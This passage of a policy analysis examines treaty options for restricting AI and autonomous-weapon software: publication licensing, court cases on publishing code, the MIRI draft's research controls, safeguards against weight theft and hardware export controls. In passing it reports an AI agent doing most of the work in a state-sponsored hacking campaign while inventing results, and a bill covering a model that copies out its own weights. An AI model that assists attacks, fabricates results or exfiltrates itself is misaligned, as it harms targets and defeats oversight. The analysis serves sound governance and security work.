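| Voluntary review | The developer, perhaps with advice from a journal or professional body | Before release, with no legal deadline | The developer's own policy | None needed, since the developer can publish anyway |
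| Notification | The developer; the authority only receives notice | 30 days before release | Whether the software belongs to the class | To a court, against a fine for failing to notify |
| Licence to publish | The licensing authority | 30 days, with one extension | Whether release would add a specific, serious danger to what is already public | To a court within weeks, where the authority must prove its case |
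| Vetted users only | The authority approves users and the developer supplies them | 14 days for each user | The user's identity, purpose and security | To a tribunal, by the user or the developer |
| Secrecy order | A defence or security ministry | Before release; the order lapses after a year unless renewed | Serious damage to national security from this item | To a judge in closed session, with a claim for compensation |
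| Prohibition | The treaty body or the legislature | In advance, for the whole class | Whether the software belongs to the class | A challenge to the listing, or a defence at trial |

Voluntary review has worked when the field was small. Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wants professional societies to adopt codes of conduct against software that can choose to kill people. But a single programmer who disagrees can publish within hours, and reviewers will probably not know until the software is public.

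Notification takes little effort and gives the authority time to talk to the developer or move to a stricter measure. It fails if nobody reads the notices. If an office has received hundreds of them and never asked a question, it is probably filing them unread.

Officials could use a publication licence to suppress software by never deciding on the application. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the MIRI draft, treats thirty days of silence as approval of a proposed training run, but lets the agency extend the period as often as it likes. A publication licence on those terms would allow the same indefinite delay. The authority should also have to check what is already available and whether it has judged that software by the same standard, because without those answers it has no basis for a refusal. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter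 to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the capability that worried the department, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard.

The Anthropic case also shows vetted access in practice. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, sent two weeks after the first, which lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for entities on an attached list and their foreign employees. The process was fast but otherwise weak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government does not make such letters public, and S&P Global (2026) reports that an official told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. DW reports that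 the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactive work on security risks. A treaty that uses vetted access should require published criteria and written reasons.

There is an important difference between letting approved users query a hosted model and giving them the weights. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later the weights were on a file-sharing network.

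Secrecy orders work only if the government learns about the software in time. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, agencies can order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret, and Scher and colleagues count hundreds of such orders on cryptography over the decades. A programmer can post code without applying for anything, so secrecy orders for software would also need a duty to notify the government. Work that the state pays for is easier to control. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) recognised contracts in which the US government funds research and keeps the right to withhold permission to publish. Armed forces pay for much of the software that this class is meant to cover, so such contracts could restrict much of it without restricting anyone else's speech.

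A prohibition is easy to administer because it needs no case-by-case decisions, but this also means that nobody can correct for a bad definition in individual cases. For the drone module, it seems enough to require notification for software that recognises targets and divides them among aircraft, and a licence for software that also attacks without human approval. Secrecy orders would suit individual military items.

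### What courts have said about publishing code

Most of the case law is American, and American courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had drawn on unclassified sources and interviews, but the Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The judge doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a country get the bomb sooner. About six months later, a newspaper published a letter with much the same content, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on it, so the decision is only a trial judge's preliminary order and doesn't bind other courts.

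A government defending a ban on weapon code could argue that its case is stronger than the one against Morland, because a reader can run the code. It would still have to show a comparably grave danger, and most drone software is far less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb.

The encryption cases came closer to software. Daniel Bernstein described an encryption method called Snuffle in a paper and in source code, and the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish them. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the federal appeal court in California held that his source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The panel objected to the officials' wide discretion and to the lack of firm time limits and prompt court review. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before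 the court issued a new one. *Bernstein* is therefore no longer binding, but a drafter can use the panel's objections as a checklist for any licence to publish.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that judges must also consider what the code can do. The decision is still binding in the circuit's four states, which include Ohio and Michigan. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials had allowed him to export the code in a printed book chapter but not in electronic form. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. The distinction between print and electronic form is not worth copying, because printed code can be scanned. In the 1990s, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source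 code of the encryption program PGP and had a working version soon afterwards.

Model weights may get less protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, because a person can read an algorithm but not billions of numbers. If that is right, American courts are more likely to uphold a ban on publishing weights than a ban on publishing a drone controller's source code, though the law on both is unsettled.

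In 2013 a Texas company, Defense Distributed, posted files for a plastic pistol that people could print at home. The State Department told it to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed export. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the case went on, holding that the possible harm to national security outweighed the harm to the company. The government settled in 2018 and then, in January 2020, wrote the gun-file exception into the dual-use rules. The United States therefore does restrict the posting of working files on the internet, but the 2016 decision did not settle whether this violates the right to free speech.

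The Dutch government went further and required a licence for a scientific paper. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible through the air between ferrets. In 2012 officials told him that sending his manuscript to an American journal was an export under EU law. He applied under protest and got the licence within days, but his institution still challenged the requirement in court. In 2013 a district court held that neither the exemption for public-domain information nor the one for basic research covered the paper. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 because the licence had already been granted, and left the question open. On the district court's reading, information is not in the public domain until someone has published it, so the first publication needs a licence, whereas under the American rule it does not. A treaty that used the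 term "public-domain software" without defining it could therefore mean different things in the Netherlands and the United States.

Under human rights law outside the United States, whether a restriction is lawful depends mostly on whether it is necessary and proportionate. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for national security or certain other aims. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 34, a government must also show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and must choose the least intrusive measure that works. A blanket ban on drone software would probably fail that test, but a licensing requirement for software that attacks people without human approval has a fair chance of passing.

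The European Court of Human Rights accepts some prior restraints after close scrutiny. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), it accepted an early ban on newspaper reports about *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, but not keeping the ban in place after the book had come out in the United States. The American Convention on Human Rights, which binds most of Latin America, is stricter. Its Article 13 forbids prior censorship, with a narrow exception for public entertainment, and allows only liability after publication. Some states may therefore be unable to require a licence to publish. The treaty should let them use penalties after release instead.

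### The MIRI draft's restrictions on research

All these cases concerned finished work. Scher and colleagues would stop some of the research itself. Article VIII of their draft restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
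- designs for better AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robotics for specific tasks, stays legal. A Research Controls division within the draft's technical body classifies restricted work as either "controlled", which national authorities must monitor, or "prohibited". Parties may not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Each party's agency keeps in touch with researchers in related fields, penalises violations and runs a secure channel for people who accidentally discover a restricted result. The United States and China would check compliance by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in high-risk organisations.

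The draft goes this far because compute thresholds erode, as described above. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes a training run at the draft's upper limit today would take one at the lower limit in about 4.2 years. Sixteen H100 chips could then handle the run, and the draft does not require monitoring for a cluster of that size. If the estimate is roughly right, a treaty that limits only hardware would not stay effective for long.

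Their precedents are less convincing. They cite the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act but concede that its constitutionality remains unresolved. They also cite the use of arms-export rules against private cryptography until 1996. Woodward and Rogoyski describe those controls as a failure because the knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software, and the government had dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000. The scarcity of uranium and plutonium reinforced nuclear secrecy. The nearest equivalent for AI is chips, but the draft bans research partly because its drafters expect chips to matter less over time.

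The companion draft is broader. It restricts any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using frontier models, as well as research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and it has no general exemption for applications. The agency's Director-General could change the boundary immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. This automatic expiry is worth copying because a wrong classification would lapse without anyone having to reverse it.

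Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it as unavoidable for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence. They accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence, and that narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control would reduce abuse. This will persuade readers who already share their forecast, but it doesn't help a researcher whose government classifies her work as prohibited because she has embarrassed a minister. Articles VIII and IX let researchers ask for clarification or for a change to the definitions, but don't give them a right to an independent appeal. The draft would be better if it did.

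The number of people affected depends on how far the ban on teaching and publishing extends. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. It may be possible to keep track of the 5,000, but a rule about what lecturers may teach would cover far more people and be much harder to enforce.

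### Whether withholding code helps

Chertoff and Russell appear to disagree mostly because Russell addresses whether the code will spread and Chertoff addresses whether armed groups can use it. Commercial drones can already fly through dense obstacles and lock onto a particular person, and Russell thinks that once somebody adapts that software to kill, "there is no practical way to prevent the spread of this code". He would control the drones instead. Chertoff thinks armed groups lack the tacit knowledge to exploit the code, and he worries more about groups that buy finished weapons. If both are right, a publication rule would do little, because the code would spread anyway and the armed groups that got it couldn't use it.

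Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software, have weakened Chertoff's point. Woodward and Rogoyski describe people with little or no programming skill producing working software by telling a model what they want. In a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, an agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt.

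None of this is direct evidence about drones. The hackers were state-sponsored and presumably skilled, only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and people had to check the agent's work because it invented results. The models also did worse at reverse engineering, which is needed to extract software from a captured weapon. And an agent on a laptop cannot find out why a drone drifts in a crosswind or why a bomb release jams in the cold. It can help with steps that a weak programmer struggles with, such as connecting a target recogniser to an autopilot and working out why the combination crashes. Chertoff's cases showed that armed groups were bad at this in 2018, but they are much weaker evidence about a group with a good coding agent.

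This strengthens the case for withholding code in one respect, because published code becomes more useful to a group that could not have adapted it alone. But an agent may be able to write an equivalent from a general description, in which case withholding the original achieves little. Which effect matters more depends on what the software contains. An agent can probably reconstruct a routine that divides targets among aircraft, but it cannot reconstruct ten thousand infrared images of military vehicles, or the settings that an army arrived at after two years of testing under jamming. A publication rule for weapon software should therefore focus on trained recognisers, their data and test results more than on ordinary source code.

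Russell's remedy has a similar weakness. He wants remotely piloted weapons to have no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that a software change cannot make them autonomous. This is a good design rule for new weapons, but someone with basic tools can add the connection.

### How much delay a restriction might buy

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight general-purpose models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Closed developers currently achieve roughly this much delay by withholding their weights while others publish theirs.

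A treaty that bound only the developers of closed models would not lengthen the delay before published models catch up with theirs. It has to bind the companies that publish, and the added delay is then the gap between the best publisher inside the treaty and the best one outside. To take invented figures, if the best publisher inside trails the closed models by four months and the best one outside trails them by ten, the treaty adds six months. If the best one outside trails them by only five, it adds one month. This is why a publication ban without China, whose companies now lead in open-weight models, would be close to pointless.

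Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a test of 41 recent flaws in a browser engine, the model scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the best closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The assessors had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got weaker results from them. A delay of a few months may therefore matter much more for one capability than for another, and it helps only if defenders use the time to fix their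 systems.

The measured lag does not apply to weapon software. Researchers could measure it because companies publish models every few weeks and all of them can be run on the same tests. Armies don't publish their targeting software, so nobody can compare it with the free alternatives. The lag also varies by component. It is zero for parts that are already public, such as autopilots, but a tested swarm controller may never be published. Drone wreckage would provide better evidence if investigators dated when a function first appeared in an army's drones and when it first appeared in an insurgent group's.

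### Mirrors, anonymous releases and what remains possible

Defense Distributed took its pistol files down within days, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites. Restricted software would spread the same way. A court can order a hosting company to delete a file, which stops casual users from finding it, but copies appear on servers in countries that ignore the order, and file-sharing networks have no central copy to delete.

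An anonymous release is harder for the authorities to deal with because they have nobody to license, warn or prosecute. If few people had the software, the authorities may still be able to trace the leaked copy to its holder, but only if the holders had made each copy slightly different or kept access records before the leak.

Some measures remain useful after software is released. The authorities can stop the original developer from publishing updates, which matters most for software that needs regular repair. They can tell defenders what the software does, so that armies can adjust their jamming or companies can patch the flaws it exploits. They can also monitor the hardware needed to run a large AI model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte each it needs about 35 H100 chips to hold them in memory, more than twice the sixteen that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. But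 compression reduces that number, and a user can run the model slowly from ordinary computer memory. Monitoring hardware would not work for a drone's target recogniser, because it runs on a processor that costs less than the drone.

The authorities should also stop punishing people for sharing material that is already public. The *Spycatcher* judgment supports this, and researchers who need a licence to email a file that anyone can download will soon stop applying for licences. The treaty could require a review within, say, sixty days of a confirmed release, after which the entry would either lapse or narrow to whatever has not yet leaked.

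## Requiring safeguards against copying

Most organisations that hold restricted software do not want to publish it, but they can lose it when an employee leaves with a copy, hackers break into the network, an enemy recovers a crashed drone or a foreign buyer sells the weapon on. GovAI wants a treaty to require safeguards "to prevent copying of software". A drafter should avoid the word "prevent", because if every successful theft put the victim's government in breach, governments would hide thefts and the other parties would learn of them late. The duty should be to hinder unauthorised copying and to report a suspected loss within a few days. The word "unauthorised" is needed because developers routinely make backups and load the same weights onto thousands of chips.

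A state would carry out this duty differently for each kind of holder. It can require developers by law to track and protect each copy and report losses. Its own armed forces are harder to supervise because civilian regulators rarely get access to classified networks or weapons depots. The law should therefore name an inspector who has security clearance and doesn't report to the commanders of the units concerned. To get a licence, exporters would have to build safeguards into the version they sell. The National Interest adds that designers should work out during testing how easily an enemy could extract AI features from a captured weapon, and how the weapon could destroy them first.

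### Safeguards for each threat

Encryption scrambles a file so that only somebody with the key can read it. It protects stored software from intruders if the key is kept elsewhere, but it doesn't protect running software, because the processor needs the readable version. Confidential computing reduces this weakness by keeping the data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a sealed part of the processor. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a report on securing model weights and found overwhelming agreement that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not yet ready for production.

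Protecting the encryption keys is as important as encrypting the software. A holder can store the keys in a separate hardware device that only two authorised people acting together can unlock, so that a dishonest employee cannot decrypt the software alone.

Encryption does not stop theft by the many employees who need legitimate access to the software. The simplest remedy is to give fewer people access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure if more than a few dozen people are allowed to access them, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A less disruptive measure is an interface that lets staff run or adjust a model without direct access to its weights. Logging every access helps investigators identify a thief and may deter theft, but only if somebody reads the logs and the staff they cover cannot alter them.

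Their size gives large models some protection against copying. At a capped rate of ten megabits a second, copying a terabyte of weights out of a building takes about nine days, which gives the security team time to notice, while copying a 50-megabyte target recogniser takes forty seconds. A cap on outgoing data may therefore be worth requiring for general-purpose AI, but it would do little to protect drone software. Even for general-purpose AI, RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such caps work and how much they would disrupt legitimate use.

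A captured drone gives the enemy the software, the processor and possibly the key together. Designers can bind the software to a secret inside one processor, so that a copy will not run elsewhere. They can also add a tamper response, which erases the key when somebody opens the casing. The enemy may jam a radio command to delete the key, so a lost drone has to erase it automatically, for instance when its mission time runs out. Automatic erasure will sometimes disable a working weapon after a hard landing or a delayed flight. Soldiers who lose drones this way will want to switch the feature off, so inspectors should check drones in front-line units as well as samples at the factory.

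Binding software to a processor stops a buyer from moving it to another aircraft, but not from selling the aircraft with the software inside. The seller can address resale with keys that expire unless it renews them, though a government that buys such a weapon then depends on the seller's goodwill in the middle of a war. A key that lasts a year reduces that dependence, but may also give an illicit customer up to a year's use of the weapon.

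### Three ways to write the duty

A prescriptive rule names the measures:

> Every holder shall encrypt all stored copies of restricted software, keep the keys in a separate hardware device that only two authorised people acting together can open, and maintain a register of all copies and of everyone with access to them.

An inspector picks copies from the register, checks that they are encrypted, watches two people open the device, and searches a sample of servers and laptops for unregistered copies. Two inspectors will usually reach the same verdict. But a holder can meet every listed requirement and still leave attackers another way to get the weights. RAND counted 38 ways attackers might do so, in nine categories, and warned that strong protection against one category does not make up for a gap in another. The list of requirements also goes out of date.

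A performance rule states the result and leaves the means to the holder:

> Every holder shall protect restricted software so that neither a well-resourced criminal group nor an employee acting alone is likely to obtain a usable copy.

An inspector cannot directly observe how likely the software is to be copied, so they would study the security design and commission a team to try to copy a dummy file. If the team fails, the inspector learns only that this team could not do it in the time it had. Testing is even harder if the rule requires protection against foreign intelligence services, because only a comparable service could run a realistic test, and no government is likely to invite one into its arms contractors.

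A due-diligence rule asks for reasonable effort:

> Every holder shall take the measures that are reasonable given the danger of the software, the attackers likely to seek it and the cost of protection, and shall record its reasons.

Under this rule, the inspector reads the record and compares it with what similar holders do. The rule suits small firms and adapts to new technology. But a lenient government can always conclude that better protection would have cost too much, and two governments can enforce very different standards under the same wording. After a theft, however, almost any measures look inadequate.

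A treaty could combine a performance goal in the main text with a short list of minimum measures in an annex, and let the software's holder substitute another measure if it explains in writing how that measure achieves the same purpose. For drones, the annex should also require a laboratory to examine a sample unit as if an enemy had captured it.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's report is the best-known model for a performance rule. It defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and suggests measures for each.

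| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

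The levels give governments and companies a common vocabulary. RAND argues that without one, organisations that set their own requirements can reach very different ideas of what robust security means. It also says that its lists of measures are not a compliance regime, so a treaty that copied them word for word would make RAND's advice legally binding.

RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed on details at SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. This suggests that, up to about SL3, inspectors could certify that a system would stop the attackers it was designed to stop. For higher levels, a treaty can require particular measures, but a certificate that a system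 would stop a major intelligence service would mean little.

A lack of reported thefts would not prove that none had occurred, because skilled intruders often go undetected for years. RAND also points out that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services target domestic organisations. In those countries, the government responsible for enforcing the safeguards may also be the one most likely to steal the weights.

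### What developers and governments have adopted

The most detailed rules so far are in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. The developer defines a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. An appendix lists security objectives and a measure for each. For example, the developer keeps a register of every device that stores the weights to account for all copies, and checks the backgrounds of staff who might get access to guard against insiders. The developer may substitute other measures if it justifies them in a report to the EU's AI Office. The code mentions RAND's report as relevant guidance.

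This is close to the combination proposed above, except that the developer chooses the goal. The code requires the developer to consider the model's capabilities but sets no minimum level. The duty ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. That exemption is sensible in principle, but a downloadable model may be better overall and still be worse at the dangerous task. A treaty should therefore compare models only on the restricted capability.

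According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in ways other than following the code, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Act does not apply to AI built exclusively for military use, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

Some developers had already set similar standards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that Anthropic released its Sonnet 4.5 model under ASL-3, a company standard with security requirements meant to stop attackers such as criminal groups, but not targeted attacks by the most capable states. A sample framework from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sets RAND's SL3 as the minimum and requires stronger security for riskier models. Companies can change their own standards at any time, which limits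 the standards' value as treaty safeguards.

In the United States, the states have moved first. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from January 2027, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Tam's *United States* reports that Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028 and that federal measures remain mostly voluntary. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. But it counts the theft of weights as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, which is far too late for nonproliferation. A Senate bill published by GovInfo, which covers companies that supply advanced models to the Defense Department,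 has a better definition because it counts the theft itself. The bill also covers a model that copies out its own weights, and institutes now test whether AI models can replicate themselves.

In December 2025, Congress enacted a provision requiring the Pentagon to write a security framework for its AI and to weigh the costs of each requirement against the benefits (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026) explain that the framework will be added to defence contracts and to the department's certification programme for contractors. This is the nearest current equivalent to a safeguard duty for weapon software, since it covers the companies that develop, store or host AI for the armed forces. Although the statute is worded as a due-diligence rule, contractors will probably experience it as a prescriptive one because certifiers will need a checklist.

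*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US federal agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, with independent examiners working inside the companies. It models these levels on the categories used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Its main advantage over the EU code is that developers would not choose their own level of protection.

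### The precedent of anti-aircraft missiles

Exporting states have tried to build safeguards into weapons before. The UK government's *Guidance on MANPADs* says that states treat shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles (MANPADS) as a unique threat to civil aviation because they are relatively cheap and easy to acquire. In the 1980s the United States gave several hundred Stinger missiles to Afghan resistance groups. It later offered $100,000 or more for each one but recovered only a few dozen, according to Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015).

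Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's export guidelines for these missiles, adopted in 2003 and amended in 2007, states should add technical performance or launch-control features to newly designed models. Such a feature might require a code or disable the missile outside a set area. But Small Arms Survey found that, as of 2015, apparently no missile had a secure control of this kind.

The wording of the clause helps to explain why. It covers only new designs, applies only "as such technologies become available", and says that the features should not reduce the weapon's effectiveness for its legal user. A manufacturer can use any of these conditions to avoid adding the features for decades. The last is especially easy to invoke, because a Stinger operator learns to activate, aim and fire the missile within ten seconds, and entering a code takes time. Small Arms Survey thought the electronics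 were manageable, since nuclear weapons already have coded locks. It expected the larger burden to be the system for issuing codes, replacing expired ones and returning weapons to a depot for resetting.

Autonomous drones are easier to equip with these safeguards because they already contain a processor and their crews can usually authorise them before take-off. A treaty should therefore set a date after which no drone in the restricted class may be exported without the safeguards, and should let a technical body, rather than the manufacturer, decide whether an exception is justified.

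The Wassenaar guidelines also call for buyers to count their missiles every month and, where possible, to store them apart from their launchers. Storing software apart from its keys is a good rule too, but monthly counts would not reveal copying, because the original stays in place.

### Copyright and trade-secret law

Article 11 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty (1996) requires states to provide legal remedies against people who get around the technical measures that authors use to protect their works, but it does not require authors to use such measures. A company that left the code of a swarm controller on an open server would not breach any duty under Article 11.

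Copyright protects the owner's interest, which may be to sell. If a developer licenses its targeting software to a reckless buyer, the buyer's copy does not infringe copyright, however dangerous it is. If someone steals the software, the owner can sue, but a lawsuit is little use against an armed group abroad, and the owner may prefer to keep the theft quiet. It is also unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, since a training process, not a person, produces them.

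Some national copyright laws go further than the copyright treaty and ban tools for circumventing protection. A nonproliferation treaty could include a similar ban, but this would risk repeating the 2013 mistake with intrusion software, because researchers need similar tools to test whether safeguards work. US law has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, and officials consider further exemptions every three years. Any treaty ban on tools would need comparable exemptions from the start.

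Trade-secret law comes closer to a duty. Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, protects commercially valuable secrets only if the person who controls them has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. Courts have decided many cases about which steps are reasonable, and a drafter who chooses a due-diligence rule can draw on them.

Trade secret law leaves owners free to be careless with their secrets or to disclose them. American and EU law also generally allow people to discover a secret independently or by studying a product they have lawfully acquired. This makes sense for a coffee machine, since competitors learn from each other's designs, but it would also let a drone's buyer reverse-engineer its software. The treaty therefore has to ban this separately, and export contracts have to repeat the ban.

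### How much fewer and safer holders help

The formula given earlier for the chance of a leak shows what these safeguards might achieve. If 50 independent holders each have a 2 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. With 25 holders at 1 per cent each, it is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22 per cent. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured the true rates. Halving only the number of holders, or only the risk at each, gives about 40 per cent. Approving half as many buyers therefore reduces the risk about as much as making every holder twice as secure, and is probably cheaper.

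Even the better case implies an average of one leak every four years, against one a year in the worse case.

The calculation assumes that leaks at different holders are independent, which is rarely true. Holders may use the same security product, so that one flaw exposes all of them. If each holder's overall risk stayed the same, sharing a product would reduce the chance of at least one leak, because leaks would tend to happen together. In practice, however, a shared product adds a risk of its own. If the 25 safer holders also faced a 5 per cent yearly chance of a flaw that exposed them all, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 22 to about 26 per cent. A treaty that prescribes one product for everybody creates this risk.

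Holders also differ in security, and attackers look for the weakest. Suppose that 24 of the 25 have a risk of 0.5 per cent and the last has 13 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent and the total risk is about 23 per cent, but without the weak holder the total falls to about 11 per cent. This is a strong argument for setting a minimum standard and refusing exports to buyers who cannot meet it. When strong holders improve their security further, some attackers will try somewhere else.

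The assumption of independence fails for captured weapons. Suppose that an army loses 1,000 drones in a year and that each gives the enemy one chance in a thousand of recovering the software. If those chances were independent, the enemy would have about a 63 per cent chance of recovering it at least once. But the drones share a design, so an enemy who can extract the software from one can probably do it with any of them, and one who fails with the first few will probably keep failing. The risk therefore depends mainly on whether the design resists examination, and losing fewer drones would hardly reduce it.

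Design also affects how many parties hold the software. The National Interest notes that a separate AI combat core may be easier to guard, whereas the designers of a highly integrated aircraft may have to share its software widely. Strict limits on access should come first for a separate core, which a thief could reuse elsewhere. An integrated system needs better control over its many subcontractors.

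### Independent rewriting and imitation

A duty to protect copies cannot stop people from writing equivalent software themselves, as GovAI concedes for basic systems. It also cannot fully contain the knowledge of how to do so. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach from weights to the techniques that make AI systems better. Some of these techniques can be conveyed by a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The paper mainly recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Protection against the most capable states could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work. A treaty could reasonably require such measures of a military laboratory developing swarm software. Applied to ordinary AI research, they would come close to the research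 controls in the MIRI draft and face most of the same objections.

When similar software turns up elsewhere, investigators need to know whether someone copied it or wrote it independently. The same rare bugs, or the small differences that identify one holder's copy, would point to copying. Without such evidence, a government accused of a leak can say that its rival developed its software independently, which may be true.

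Distillation, the imitation method described earlier, does not require a copy of the weights, so encrypting them does not stop it. RAND lists distillation as a separate route for attackers, and its SL3 measures include a limit on how many queries one set of credentials can make. Such limits slow imitation and give the developer a record to examine, but they inconvenience large legitimate customers. The problem is smaller for drone software, although a state that bought a target recogniser could train an imitation on the recogniser's outputs.

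Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that leading AI companies keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. The companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and theft. A treaty could encourage that cooperation, since companies that share the warning signs of bulk copying help others recognise the same customer. The institute proposes granting the protection only to companies that commit to regularly releasing capable open-weight models once those models pass independent risk evaluations. That may be good competition policy, but it is a bad trade for nonproliferation unless the evaluations reliably prevent the release of models with restricted capabilities.

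## Restricting hardware transfers

Anyone who steals, rewrites or imitates a restricted program still needs processors to run it. Officials can count processors because they have serial numbers, cost money, take up space and draw power.

Advanced AI chips suit this approach best. A handful of American companies design most of them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all of those designs. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A few governments can therefore influence most of the world's supply. Scher and colleagues would rely on this concentration to track newly made chips.

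Restrictions on hardware transfers are least suited to small armed drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it believes can find and select targets by itself. The drone's computer contains a Jetson Orin, a module that Nvidia makes for robots and cameras. Nvidia launched a hobbyist kit in the same family for $249 in December 2024. The camera, motors and batteries of such a drone are just as ordinary. China makes most small drones and their parts, so its government has some influence over the trade. But although China has required export licences for certain drones, engines and infrared cameras since September 2023, both sides in Ukraine still obtain Chinese parts in huge numbers.

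### What a treaty can restrict

| What changes hands | Who supplies it | What a control can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete high-end weapons | Arms firms that depend on government approval | Limit buyers, numbers and resale | The seller's government may want the sale |
| Small drones and ordinary parts | Thousands of firms and resellers | Flag large or suspicious orders | Buyers split orders or change supplier |
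| AI chips | A few designers and one dominant manufacturer | Tie each chip to an owner and an address | Smuggling through third countries |
| Chip-making equipment | One to five firms for most critical steps | Limit how many chips a country can make | Stockpiling, and slow growth of local toolmakers |
| Remote access to computing | Data centres in many countries | Limit how much certain customers can rent | Hidden owners and split accounts |

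For ordinary drone parts, a limit on quantity works better than a limit on performance. Requiring a licence to sell one buyer more than, say, 500 flight controllers a year would exempt hobbyists but still cover an army's supplier. The buyer could split the order among front companies, so sellers should also report customers who keep buying just under the limit.

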